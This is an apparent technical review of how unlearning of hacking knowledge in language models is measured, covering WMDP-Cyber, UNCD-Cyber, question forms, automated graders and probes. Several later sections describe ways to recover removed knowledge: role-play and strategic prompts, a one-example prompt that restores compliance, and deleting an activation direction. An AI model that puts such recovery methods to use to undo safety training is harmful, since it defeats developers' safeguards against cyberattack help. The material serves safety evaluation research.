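Small differences in procedure can change the result. Easley and Farquhar add up the probabilities of equivalent tokens, such as "A" and "a", before comparing the options. If a model gives 30% to "B", 28% to "A", 10% to "a" and 2% to "b", the standard procedure picks B, but theirs picks A, by 38% to 32%. They observed many cases in which this changed the answer.

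The questions have changed too. In March 2024 Li and colleagues fixed a problem in how they had shuffled the answer options. In April they removed some hacking questions because they were too long to run conveniently. These probably contained long stretches of code or data, which are closer to an attacker's real work than short questions about a tool. Scores from before these changes come from a slightly different test.

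### Results from 2024 to 2026

The first results came from Li and colleagues, who found that RMU lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2% for Zephyr-7B, from 49.7% to 29.0% for Yi-34B and from 52.0% to 30.8% for Mixtral-8x7B. Three earlier unlearning methods left Zephyr-7B between 35.0% and 39.5%. GPT-4, which they included as an upper bound, scored 55.3% without unlearning.

Experiments in 2025 produced similar drops on other models. Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, which scored 41.5% before unlearning. RMU lowered its score to 24.4% with the GitHub crawl as the forget set, and to 23.0% with generated one-line facts. Easley and Farquhar tested Gemma 2 9B, which started at 58%. LIRA lowered its score by 21.2 points and RMU by 24.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA did better than RMU, with a drop of 22.2 points compared with 18.7.

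*LLM Unlearning With LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on Zephyr-7B, including NPO, RMU and two that the paper introduced. Each method lowered the model's accuracy from 45% to between 27% and 31%.

Models that have not gone through unlearning now score much higher on the test. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores from 61.4% to 70.5% for four open-weight models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.1% for Grok 4.6, up from 83.2% for Grok 4.5. Some of the increase since GPT-4 may not reflect better knowledge of hacking. The questions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. Grok 4.6 also ran at a high reasoning setting, whereas the 2024 models had to choose a letter immediately.

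### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses will get about 25% of four-choice questions right, so only the part of a score above 25% is evidence of knowledge. Zephyr-7B started 19.0 points above chance and ended 3.2 points above it:

(28.2 − 25) / (44.0 − 25) = 3.2 / 19.0 ≈ 17%

It kept about a sixth of its score above chance. Without the correction, 28.2 divided by 44.0 would suggest that it had kept 64%.

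| Model and method | Before | After | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU (2024) | 44.0% | 28.2% | 17% |
| Yi-34B, RMU (2024) | 49.7% | 29.0% | 16% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU (2024) | 52.0% | 30.8% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B, RMU with the GitHub crawl (2025) | 41.5% | 24.4% | none |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU (2025) | 58% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA (2025) | 58% | 37% | 36% |

The score can also be used to estimate how many answers a model knows. If the model knows a fraction k of them and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 25) / 75 when the score is a percentage. By this estimate, Zephyr-7B knew about 500 of the 1,987 answers before unlearning and about 85 afterwards. These counts are rough because models can also rule out one or two options and guess among the others.

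With a finite number of questions, luck also affects the score. Near chance, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,987) ≈ 0.0097

or about one percentage point. A model that guessed every answer would score between about 23% and 27% in 95% of such tests. Zephyr-7B's 28.2% is more than three standard errors above chance, so RMU did not reduce it to guessing. But the 17% is imprecise. If the final score could be two points higher or lower, the share kept could be anything from 6% to 27%.

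The low starting scores also make methods hard to compare. Zephyr-7B can lose only 19 points, so any two methods that work fairly well will have similar scores. The seven methods in *LLM Unlearning With LLM Beliefs* finished within four points of one another. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 1.4 points if their errors are independent, so 27% and 31% probably differ, but 27% and 28% may not. The methods differed much more in the damage they did, with MMLU scores ranging from 43% to 55%.

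Scores can fall further on the biology questions, where Zephyr-7B starts at 63.7%, nearly 39 points above chance. A model as strong as Grok 4.6 would start 65 points above chance on the hacking questions. If unlearning left it with the same 17% of that margin, it would still score 36%. Under a rule that counts any score below 30% as success, that result would fail and Zephyr-7B's would pass, although both models had lost the same share of their margin above chance.

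Tuning a method on the test makes the method look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues tried many settings for each method, chose the best three partly by WMDP-Cyber accuracy, and reported their average. Picking the best of many noisy results favours those that were low by luck, which may help explain why Mistral-7B fell to 23.0%, two points below chance. Or the model may have mostly given the same letter, which was correct slightly less than a quarter of the time. Either way, a score below 25% doesn't mean that a model has forgotten more than one at 25%.

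### Harmless questions in the test

Even a perfect method should not lower the score to 25%, because some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar read a sample of 128 and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One was about the command that changes a file's permissions, and another about compressing files. A model that has lost only hazardous knowledge should still answer these as well as before.

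They used this to work out an ideal score for Gemma 2 9B. It should guess on the 108 hazardous questions and get 25% of them right. On the 20 harmless ones, they assumed that it would keep its original accuracy of 58%:

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 38.6 / 128 ≈ 30%

The assumption is cautious because the harmless questions tend to be basic, so Gemma probably does better on them than on the whole test. If it knew all 20 answers, the ideal score would be (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%. LIRA's final score was 37% and RMU's was 34%, so both are within the range that perfect unlearning could produce.

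The same calculation can be applied to Zephyr-7B as an illustration. It assumes that the 128 questions are typical and that Zephyr-7B originally did equally well on harmless and hazardous questions:

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.44) / 128 = 35.8 / 128 ≈ 28.0%

After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 28.2%. Under these assumptions, an ideal method leaves 20/128, or 16%, of any model's original score above chance. RMU left 17% for Zephyr-7B and 16% for Yi-34B, so it looks almost perfect.

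The match is probably a coincidence. RMU also damaged Zephyr-7B's general knowledge of computer security, so the model almost certainly lost some of the harmless answers. If it lost half of its above-chance score on the 20 harmless questions, about half of the 3.2 points it kept would have to come from hazardous ones. Researchers can't distinguish this from the ideal case using the overall score alone. They would have to label every question as harmless or hazardous and report a separate score for each group.

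The 30% target is uncertain. With a sample of 128 questions, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which would put Gemma's ideal score between about 28% and 33%. The estimated share also depends on the judgement of the people who read the sample, but it is close to the 14% of questions that Li and colleagues classified as background knowledge, and the two groups may overlap substantially.

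### The missing check on more dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether removing knowledge at the middle level of hazard also removes more dangerous knowledge. They could check this for biology because they had taken 122 sensitive questions out of the public set and kept them private. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. Unlearning had therefore carried over to more sensitive material, at least in multiple-choice form. With only 122 questions, the standard error near chance is about four points, so the check could have missed a modest difference.

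They ran no such check for hacking. The biology result is weak evidence about hacking, which depends more on skill and less on particular facts that a private question could test. A model might fail questions about reverse engineering and still be able to find and combine flaws in a power grid's systems, so even private multiple-choice questions would not show whether it had lost the ability to hack. A proper counterpart to the biology check would compare an unlearned model's WMDP-Cyber score with its success at actual attacks in a sealed environment.

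### What high and low scores mean

Li and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They acknowledge that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

Meta's results support the claim about high scores. Meta tested the same four models on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. It also had the models attack ten practice machines, telling them which kinds of flaw were present and, when a model failed a step, supplying the result so that it could try the next one.

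| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench tasks solved, of 40 | Guided steps completed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% |

The model with the highest WMDP-Cyber score solved the fewest competition tasks, and the one with the lowest score solved the most. On the guided steps, the two models with the higher WMDP-Cyber scores did better. These results would make sense if the questions measure knowledge that helps with single steps but not the ability to carry out a whole attack. But four models are too few to establish this, and the difference between 7 and 11 tasks could be luck. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a task, so its result may understate its ability.

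The two Grok models show a similar mismatch. The WMDP-Cyber score rose by 6.9 points from version 4.5 to 4.6, but SpaceXAI measured a rise of only 0.7 points, from 79.0% to 79.7%, on a test in which models reproduce and exploit known flaws.

The claim about low scores matters more for unlearning, and it is harder to defend. It is reasonable for an unaltered model, which learns facts about hacking and the skill of hacking from much the same training. If such a model lacks the facts, it probably lacks the skill. Unlearning can break this connection. It changes how the model handles one subject, and researchers keep the methods and settings that lower the score most, so the score can fall much more than the ability it was supposed to indicate.

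Easley and Farquhar give the extreme example of a model trained to answer A to every question. Its score would drop to about 25% without it forgetting anything about hacking. RMU is less crude but raises a similar doubt. WMDP-Cyber questions are themselves text about hacking, so a model trained with RMU may fail because it can no longer process the question, even if it still knows the answer.

The direct evidence is mixed. In favour of the claim, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of models treated with RMU, and these recovered the answers only slightly more often than guessing would. Against it, when they fine-tuned an RMU-treated Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered, although the fine-tuning used hacking documents and not the test questions. The score alone can't show whether the documents taught the model the material again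 or restored access to knowledge it had never lost.

A model can also score low because it is broken in other ways. After Zhu and colleagues treated Llama-3-8B with RMU and competition write-ups, it scored 27.0% on WMDP-Cyber, which would normally count as a success, but it could hardly do grade-school maths.

A high score after unlearning is much easier to interpret than a low one, because it shows that the method failed. One of the earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B left the model with the lowest possible fluency score in conversation, but it still chose the right letter 39.5% of the time. Easley and Farquhar saw the same pattern when they combined gradient ascent with training on the retain set. Gemma 2 9B became far less likely to write the correct answers to hacking questions in its own words, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Anyone who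 judged either model by its writing would have thought the knowledge was gone. Easley and Farquhar therefore treat a low score as necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning. A model that scores low still needs tests that don't depend on choosing a letter.

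## Scoring separate attack skills and changing the form of the question

WMDP-Cyber combines results on very different skills into one score, and all its questions are multiple choice. Either feature can hide knowledge that survived unlearning. Unlearning might remove a model's ability to take programs apart but not its ability to evade a victim's security software, or the model might pick the wrong letter and still be able to write a good answer.

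### A profile of attack skills

Lang and colleagues tackled the first problem with UNCD-Cyber, which applies cognitive diagnosis, a technique from education research, to language models. Cognitive diagnosis uses a student's exam answers to estimate how well they have mastered each part of the subject, instead of just giving a total mark.

The parts of the subject come from ATT&CK, MITRE's database of attackers' behaviour. ATT&CK describes techniques and groups them into tactics by the attacker's goal. For example, systematically guessing passwords is a technique within credential access, the tactic of stealing account names and passwords. UNCD-Cyber covers 14 tactics.

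GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy questions, each based on the description of one technique. It also wrote about 8,000 hard questions, which describe an attack with a real tool and involve 2.1 techniques on average. Seven doctoral students checked the questions, about 5,000 each if they divided them evenly. Each question has four options, and the model being tested answers with a letter, as in WMDP-Cyber.

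The two tests cover different parts of an attack. More than 60% of WMDP-Cyber is about weaponization, whereas ATT&CK treats writing an exploit as a small part of one tactic, resource development. About five-sixths of UNCD-Cyber concerns what attackers do once they are inside a machine, counting each question once for every tactic it involves. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other's main subject.

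For the easy questions, an evaluator could simply calculate the percentage of correct answers for each tactic. The hard questions are more difficult to interpret, because a wrong answer could come from a gap in any of the skills involved. The diagnosis model deals with this by predicting the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = σ( f( (θ − β) ⊙ Q ) )

θ lists the model's mastery of each skill, and β lists how much of each skill the question requires. Q has a 1 for every skill the question involves and a 0 for the others. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the entries for irrelevant skills become zero. f combines the result into one number, which rises with mastery, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns that number into a probability.

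Lang and colleagues recorded the answers of the original models and of snapshots taken during each unlearning run. They then adjusted θ, β and f until the predictions matched these answers as closely as possible. The fitted values of θ are the skill profile.

Suppose a test has 100 questions on reconnaissance and 100 on privilege escalation, all with a difficulty of 0.5, and f multiplies the difference by 5. The original model has a mastery of 0.7 in both skills. For each question, f gives 5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1, and σ(1) is 73%, so the model should get about 146 of the 200 right. Two unlearning methods then produce these models:

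| Model | Mastery of reconnaissance | Mastery of privilege escalation | Expected correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73 + 73 | 146 |
| After method A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 + 50 | 100 |
| After method B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 27 + 73 | 100 |

Both methods reduce the total to 100. But method B doesn't reduce the model's skill at privilege escalation, so an attacker who already has a foothold on a machine would find that model as useful as before.

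### What happened to eight methods

Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using threat-intelligence reports as the forget set. The mastery figures below are averages over the tactics, scaled to percentages.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama mastery | Mistral accuracy | Mistral mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.96% | 57.26 | 58.92% | 59.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.86% | 7.83 | 12.26% | 16.27 |
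| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 16.81% | 21.05 | 17.56% | 29.73 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty on changed predictions | 56.27% | 53.91 | 52.13% | 56.04 |
| NPO | 29.75% | 39.98 | 9.75% | 21.48 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 50.10% | 48.02 | 27.24% | 44.10 |
| NPO, penalty on changed predictions | 57.39% | 48.76 | 51.77% | 56.62 |
| RMU | 58.68% | 55.43 | 48.86% | 49.17 |
| Task vectors | 56.47% | 53.98 | 27.06% | 38.90 |

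RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy only from 61.96% to 58.68%, so the model kept 91% of its score above chance. Mistral-7B kept 70%. Lang and colleagues had copied RMU's settings from Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the larger drop on Mistral suggests that unsuitable settings partly explain the small drop on Llama. They are probably not the whole explanation, because Mistral still kept far more than the 17% that Zephyr-7B kept on WMDP-Cyber.

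Gradient ascent brought Llama-3-8B down to 13.86%, the lowest score of all, but guessing would give about 25%. Even with 5,000 questions, the standard error near chance is only 0.6 points, so luck can't explain an 11-point gap.

The most likely explanation is that the model's output is broken, which would fit its fluency score of 1.0, the lowest possible. If a damaged model gives the same letter every time, it scores whatever share of the questions has that letter as the answer. Lang and colleagues told GPT-4o to place the right answers at random, but it may not have spread them evenly across the letters. The model may instead be avoiding the right answers, which it could do only if it still had some information about which ones they are.

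An evaluator can tell these two cases apart by shuffling the options and rerunning the test. A model that always picks the same letter would then score about 25%, while one that avoids correct answers would still score lower.

### Whether the total misleads

Lang and colleagues argue that accuracy can give a false impression that unlearning worked. After gradient ascent with training on the retain set, Llama-3-8B scored 16.81%, but by their diagnosis it was still proficient in collection, or gathering the data an attacker wants to steal. NPO with the same addition left its reconnaissance skills largely intact. With a penalty on changed predictions, gradient ascent and NPO produced almost equal accuracy, but gradient ascent mainly weakened resource development, while NPO weakened several skills.

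They also report a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy and average mastery, so each accounts for about 86% of the variation in the other (0.93² ≈ 0.86). This is consistent with their argument about separate skills, because average mastery also combines the skills into one number and can hide the differences between them. But an evaluator who reports only that average learns little more than accuracy alone would show.

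The argument therefore depends on the estimates for single skills, which are less secure. Lang and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the averages. Their best example, the surviving collection skill, comes from a model that scored below chance. If that model favoured one answer letter, any skill for which that letter was correct more often would look intact.

It is also unclear what mastery score a model with no knowledge would get. After NPO with training on the retain set, Mistral-7B answered 27.24% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing, yet its mastery was 44.10, about three-quarters of its original score. The diagnosis may have detected knowledge that accuracy missed, or a model that guesses may get a fairly high mastery score because the formula makes no explicit allowance for guessing. Running the diagnosis on a simulated guesser would show which explanation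 is right.

Reporting accuracy for each tactic, corrected for chance, is simpler and would be enough for most evaluations. The smallest tactic in UNCD-Cyber, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others), has 1,002 questions, so the standard error of its accuracy near chance is about 1.4 percentage points. Separate scores also avoid the uneven weighting of the overall score, where persistence (keeping access to a machine) counts about eight times as much as lateral movement because it has 8,290 questions. Lang and colleagues offer a quick diagnosis from 100 questions, with GPT-4o as the examiner, but that leaves only about seven questions per tactic.

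### Forgetting in one form only

UNCD-Cyber's questions are all multiple-choice, however finely an evaluator divides the score. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested whether unlearning carries over from one form of question to another. They used facts about 200 famous people, such as the year Stephen King was born, rather than knowledge about hacking.

They used four forms: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model had to spell out character by character. The blanks and the multiple-choice questions covered the same facts, as did the direct and spelled-out questions. For each form, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The table shows how far that probability fell in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, relative to the original model.

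| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Preference training towards refusals | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

The two refusal methods train on direct questions and worked best on them. Their effect weakened as the tests became less like those questions, and it nearly disappeared in multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text, so they worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank questions as on direct ones. But they lower the probability of particular tokens, so training may have made the model less likely to produce "1947" after Stephen King's name without making it less likely to answer "A" when option A is 1947.

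The multiple-choice column somewhat understates the forgetting. If there are four options, a model without the knowledge still assigns the right letter a probability of about 25%. If we count only the probability above 25%, gradient ascent removed 31% of the knowledge and refusal training removed 9%. This correction reduces the differences between question forms but does not eliminate them.

Ye and colleagues propose their own method, which edits one layer so that the model treats one concept as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. It lowered the probability by 71%, 60%, 25% and 29% in the four forms, more than any other method. However, the method needs a name to redirect, such as a person's, and the ability to write exploits has no such name.

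Unlearning may appear to work best on one form of question only because that form is closest to the training data. A developer who trains a model to refuse hacking questions and then tests it with similar questions will get a result that makes the unlearning look more effective than it is. WMDP-Cyber would be a harder test. These experiments did not include RMU, which may show a different pattern across question forms because it disturbs the processing of the whole question.

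### Scoring written answers

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 unlearning methods using an entailment score for written answers. A separate language model reads each answer and a reference answer, then decides whether the answer implies the reference.

If the reference answer is "It changes who may open the file," the response "The command sets the file's read and write permissions" implies it. "The command deletes the file" contradicts it, and "Files are stored on disk" does neither. The entailment score is the share of responses that imply the reference answer, so a lower score after unlearning means the model reveals less. Guessing almost never earns credit, so the score doesn't have the 25% floor of a four-option multiple-choice test.

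Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget biosecurity text, then tested it on the biology questions in WMDP. They put two worked examples before each question to show the model how to format its answer, so that it would not lose credit for layout alone. They graded the answers with two specialised entailment models and GPT-4o-mini. ELM, in the last row, trains a model to answer like a novice in the subject.

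| Model | Smaller entailment model | Larger entailment model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

A near-zero entailment score can come from a model that can no longer write, so NPO may not have removed almost everything, even though it appears to have. On one question, both NPO and RMU changed the model's choice from the correct B to D. When asked to write the answer, the NPO version repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU version produced a grammatical fragment unrelated to the question. NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters down to similar low values, while RMU had changed their order.

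On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO and RMU versions had similar multiple-choice accuracy on the hazardous questions (36% and 32%) and similar entailment scores (0.28 and 0.34). But the RMU version still solved 90% of a set of grade-school maths problems, while the NPO version solved none. Anyone who reports an entailment score should also check that the model can still write sensible answers on unrelated subjects.

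In the printed example, the original model's written answer begins with the letter B, so the prompt apparently still included the four options. The model had to write out an answer, but it could choose one from the options instead of recalling it. Removing the options would make the test closer to what an attacker does, though questions that begin "Which of the following" would need rewriting first.

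### A model that refuses but still picks the right letter

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives the clearest case of the two forms disagreeing after unlearning on hacking text. The method is meant to remove hazardous abilities without affecting harmless requests in the same fields. It works in three steps:

1. The developer runs harmless technical requests through the model and records the vectors that enter a chosen part of each late layer. A standard matrix calculation then finds the directions that account for 95% of the vectors' squared length. On average, these take up 8% of the available dimensions.
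2. The developer trains the model by gradient ascent on hacking text. Before any weight change acts on a vector, the method removes the part of the vector that lies along the harmless directions.
3. After training, the developer adds the restricted changes to the original weights.

If V contains the harmless directions and ΔW is the change to the weights W, the layer's new output for a vector h is

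W·h + ΔW·(h − V·Vᵀ·h)

For example, suppose the vectors have two entries and the harmless direction is (1, 0). For a harmless request with the vector (3, 0), the bracket is (0, 0), so the output doesn't change. For a hacking request with the vector (3, 2), the bracket is (0, 2), so the change acts only on the second entry. Real harmless requests don't lie perfectly along the recorded directions, so their outputs change a little.

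Ronchetti also limits gradient ascent, which otherwise has no stopping point. Training maximizes 5·tanh(L/5) instead of the loss L, so the gradient weakens as the loss rises. It has 42% of its full strength at a loss of 5 and 7% at a loss of 10.

The forget text was 800 passages from Li and colleagues' GitHub crawl. Ronchetti tested the results with 519 pairs of requests from ConceptGuard, a collection that matches each hazardous request with a harmless one. Not all the pairs are about hacking. Qwen3.5-4B complied with 93 of the hazardous requests (17.92%) before unlearning and 8 (1.54%) afterward, a relative fall of 91.4%. Its accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, so it kept 95% of its margin above chance.

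The results for four models help explain the difference. They come from another measurement on the same 519 pairs, in which Qwen's compliance fell by 83%, from 22.5% to 3.9%. The exact size of the effect therefore depends on the procedure.

| Model | Compliance with hazardous requests | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
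| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen already refused most hazardous requests before unlearning. SmolLM3 refused almost none, and the same training had no useful effect on it. According to Ronchetti, training against technical text makes a technical answer less likely, so a model that has learned to refuse does that instead, but SmolLM3 had no such habit. Ronchetti concludes that the method strengthens refusals and leaves the facts in place. Only Granite's WMDP-Cyber score fell substantially, and its general knowledge fell too.

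A small change in the prompt also restored much of the compliance. When Ronchetti placed one harmless question and its answer before each hazardous request, the unlearned Qwen complied with 15.80% of the requests, about ten times the rate without the example. The original model complied with 37.38% with the same example, so unlearning still reduced compliance, but by much less than the headline figure suggests.

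This unlearning looks successful if tested only with open requests, and seems to have almost no effect if tested only with WMDP-Cyber. The model is less willing to help a casual user who asks directly, but Ronchetti points out that someone who has narrowed a problem down to a few possible answers could still ask the model to choose among them.

### Strategic prompts and invented authors

Open requests can take many forms. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared plain questions with prompts designed to bring back forgotten information. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the biographies of 200 invented authors, then used four methods, including NPO and RMU, to remove its knowledge of two of them.

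On the standard measure for this task, several unlearned models behaved almost like a model that had never read the two biographies. The researchers then tried eight kinds of strategic prompt, such as role play and hypothetical questions, and had another model rewrite the unsuccessful ones. An automated grader found leaked information in 72.8% to 84.3% of the responses, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, so changing the wording alone rarely recovered the information.

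In November the same researchers presented the study in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), which describes the result as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The result is a warning that hacking knowledge may also be recoverable after unlearning, but it can't be used to estimate how much. The model had learned the invented facts in a short fine-tuning run just before the unlearning, and each fact has one correct answer. Most hacking knowledge is not learned that way and does not have a single correct answer.

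The leak rates also need a better baseline. Some of the strategic prompts were multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options, so a model never trained on the biographies would sometimes choose it. Running the same prompts on such a model would show how many of the apparent leaks were guesses or mistakes by the grader.

### How far to trust an automated grader

These tests produce tens of thousands of answers, so they depend on automated graders. Gupta and colleagues checked their grader by reading ten responses themselves, and their judgments matched its scores on seven. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35% to 93%. They also counted a response as a leak if the grader scored it above 0.2, apparently on a scale up to 1, so a partly correct answer could count.

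Their grader's scores had a 0.92 correlation with a simple measure of word overlap between the response and the reference answer. This is good evidence that the grader works for invented biographies, where a correct answer usually contains a particular name or date. It would be weaker evidence for hacking, because a useful explanation of an attack can share few words with the reference, and a response can repeat all the right terms without being useful.

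The three graders in Fan and colleagues' experiment ranked the methods in nearly the same order, but their scores differed. GPT-4o-mini gave the original model 0.62, and the larger entailment model gave it 0.72. If every unlearned model had to score below 0.15, RMU would pass with GPT-4o-mini and fail with either entailment model. Dividing by the original model's score reduces the differences between graders. RMU kept 19% of the original score with GPT-4o-mini and 23% or 24% with the entailment models.

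Many graders also have too few categories. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) shows how several unlearned models answered the same factual questions. Some of the answers are a syllable repeated endlessly, one is fluent but names the wrong people, and another is a refusal on the grounds that the information can't be verified. A grader that checks only for the correct answer would score all of these as equally successful unlearning. But gibberish suggests that the model is damaged, a jailbreak may get past a refusal, and a confident false answer could mislead a legitimate user.

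Ronchetti's measure has the opposite gap, because it records whether the model complies or refuses but not the quality of its answer. A fluent but useless answer to a hazardous request can therefore count as compliance. On the harmless requests, Granite complied 99.8% of the time after unlearning, although its MMLU score had fallen by 20 points. Ronchetti also doesn't say who or what judged compliance.

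An evaluator can reduce these problems by having people with security experience mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. With 200 answers and 90% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate is about two percentage points. The sample should include many answers that the grader counted as failures, since missing knowledge that the model still has is the more dangerous error. When only 8 of 519 requests are counted as successes, people can read all 8, but if the grader wrongly failed 5 of the other 511, correcting those mistakes would raise the success rate by more than half.

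Even security experts can't always judge a hacking answer by reading it. One wrong digit in a memory address can make an otherwise correct exploit fail, and a confused explanation may contain working code. The grader has to run the code from such answers in a sealed environment.

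## Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

After unlearning, a model can fail a question because it no longer holds the answer, or because it holds the answer but can't express it. Its answers alone don't show which. The difference matters because someone may recover hidden knowledge by finding the right prompt, undoing a small internal change or fine-tuning the model a little, none of which would work if the knowledge were gone.

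Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, and the weights of a model that knows this depend on it. Now imagine a world where the answer is 1949, in which a developer trains a model and applies unlearning in the same way. If unlearning removed the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

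I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the weights after training, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, a model that knows the date holds one bit of information about it, and a model that has truly lost the date holds none. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

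No one can calculate this quantity for a real model, because that would mean training many models in many invented worlds. Evaluators instead look for remaining knowledge by reading the numbers a model computes, altering a small part of the model, or training it further. If any of these methods recovers answers that the evaluator did not supply, the knowledge survived. Failing to recover answers is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a better attempt might have worked.

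### What the 2024 probes missed

A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains on a model's activations. For a four-choice question, a linear probe takes the vector h from one layer and gives each option a score:

score = w·h + b

Each option has its own w and b, and the option with the highest score is the probe's answer. The evaluator trains the probe on some questions and tests it on others. High accuracy suggests that the activations encode the information even if the model doesn't express it, as *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) explains.

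A probe can fail on a model that still has the knowledge, because the probe reads activations and the model stores its knowledge in its weights. In 2024, Li and colleagues' probes did little better than guessing on models treated with RMU, which seemed to show that RMU had removed the knowledge. But RMU leaves the later layers' weights untouched and sends those layers vectors they can't process, so they don't compute the answer and a probe can't find it there. The same weights might still produce the answer from an undisturbed vector. Deeb and Roger add that people have jailbroken RMU-treated models with hand-written prompts, even though probes and many automated attacks fail on these models.

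Arditi and Chughtai later concluded that RMU's effect is mostly shallow. As *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes their method, they ran the original model and the unlearned one on forget text and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations. This gave a single direction d, which they deleted from the unlearned model's activations:

h′ = h − (h·d)·d

Here d has length 1. With the direction gone, an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B recovered some of the knowledge it had seemed to lose.

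The August 2026 study that describes this method also tested it on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had unlearned on biology text. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Deleting the direction raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, which closes 57% of the gap. Deleting random directions had no significant effect, and accuracy on MMLU stayed level. The direction is a single list of a few thousand numbers, the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers to hundreds of questions, which must have come from the weights.

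The study also tested whether these models were simply refusing to answer. In ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, deleting the direction that controls refusals cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, yet accuracy on the biology questions didn't rise. Ronchetti's unlearning of hacking text, by contrast, mostly strengthened refusals. Knowledge can therefore be hidden in more than one way, and a test that removes one kind of obstacle may miss another.

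### Ranking the answers by their text

The most direct evidence on hacking knowledge comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap scored 23 public models that other researchers had put through unlearning, testing each on WMDP-Cyber in two ways. The first was the usual choice among four letters. The second dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer.

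A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the correct answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 2% and the second, after the first, 50%. The whole answer then has a probability of 1%. If the three wrong answers have probabilities of 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.1%, the correct one ranks first, although the model would hardly ever write it. The ranking can therefore reveal a preference too weak to show in ordinary use. It also has to account for length, because a longer answer's probability is a product of more terms and tends to be lower.

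In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer's text still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, even though the models seemed to have lost the knowledge by the usual test. According to the news site Infobae, their accuracy fell towards chance level while their general performance held up.

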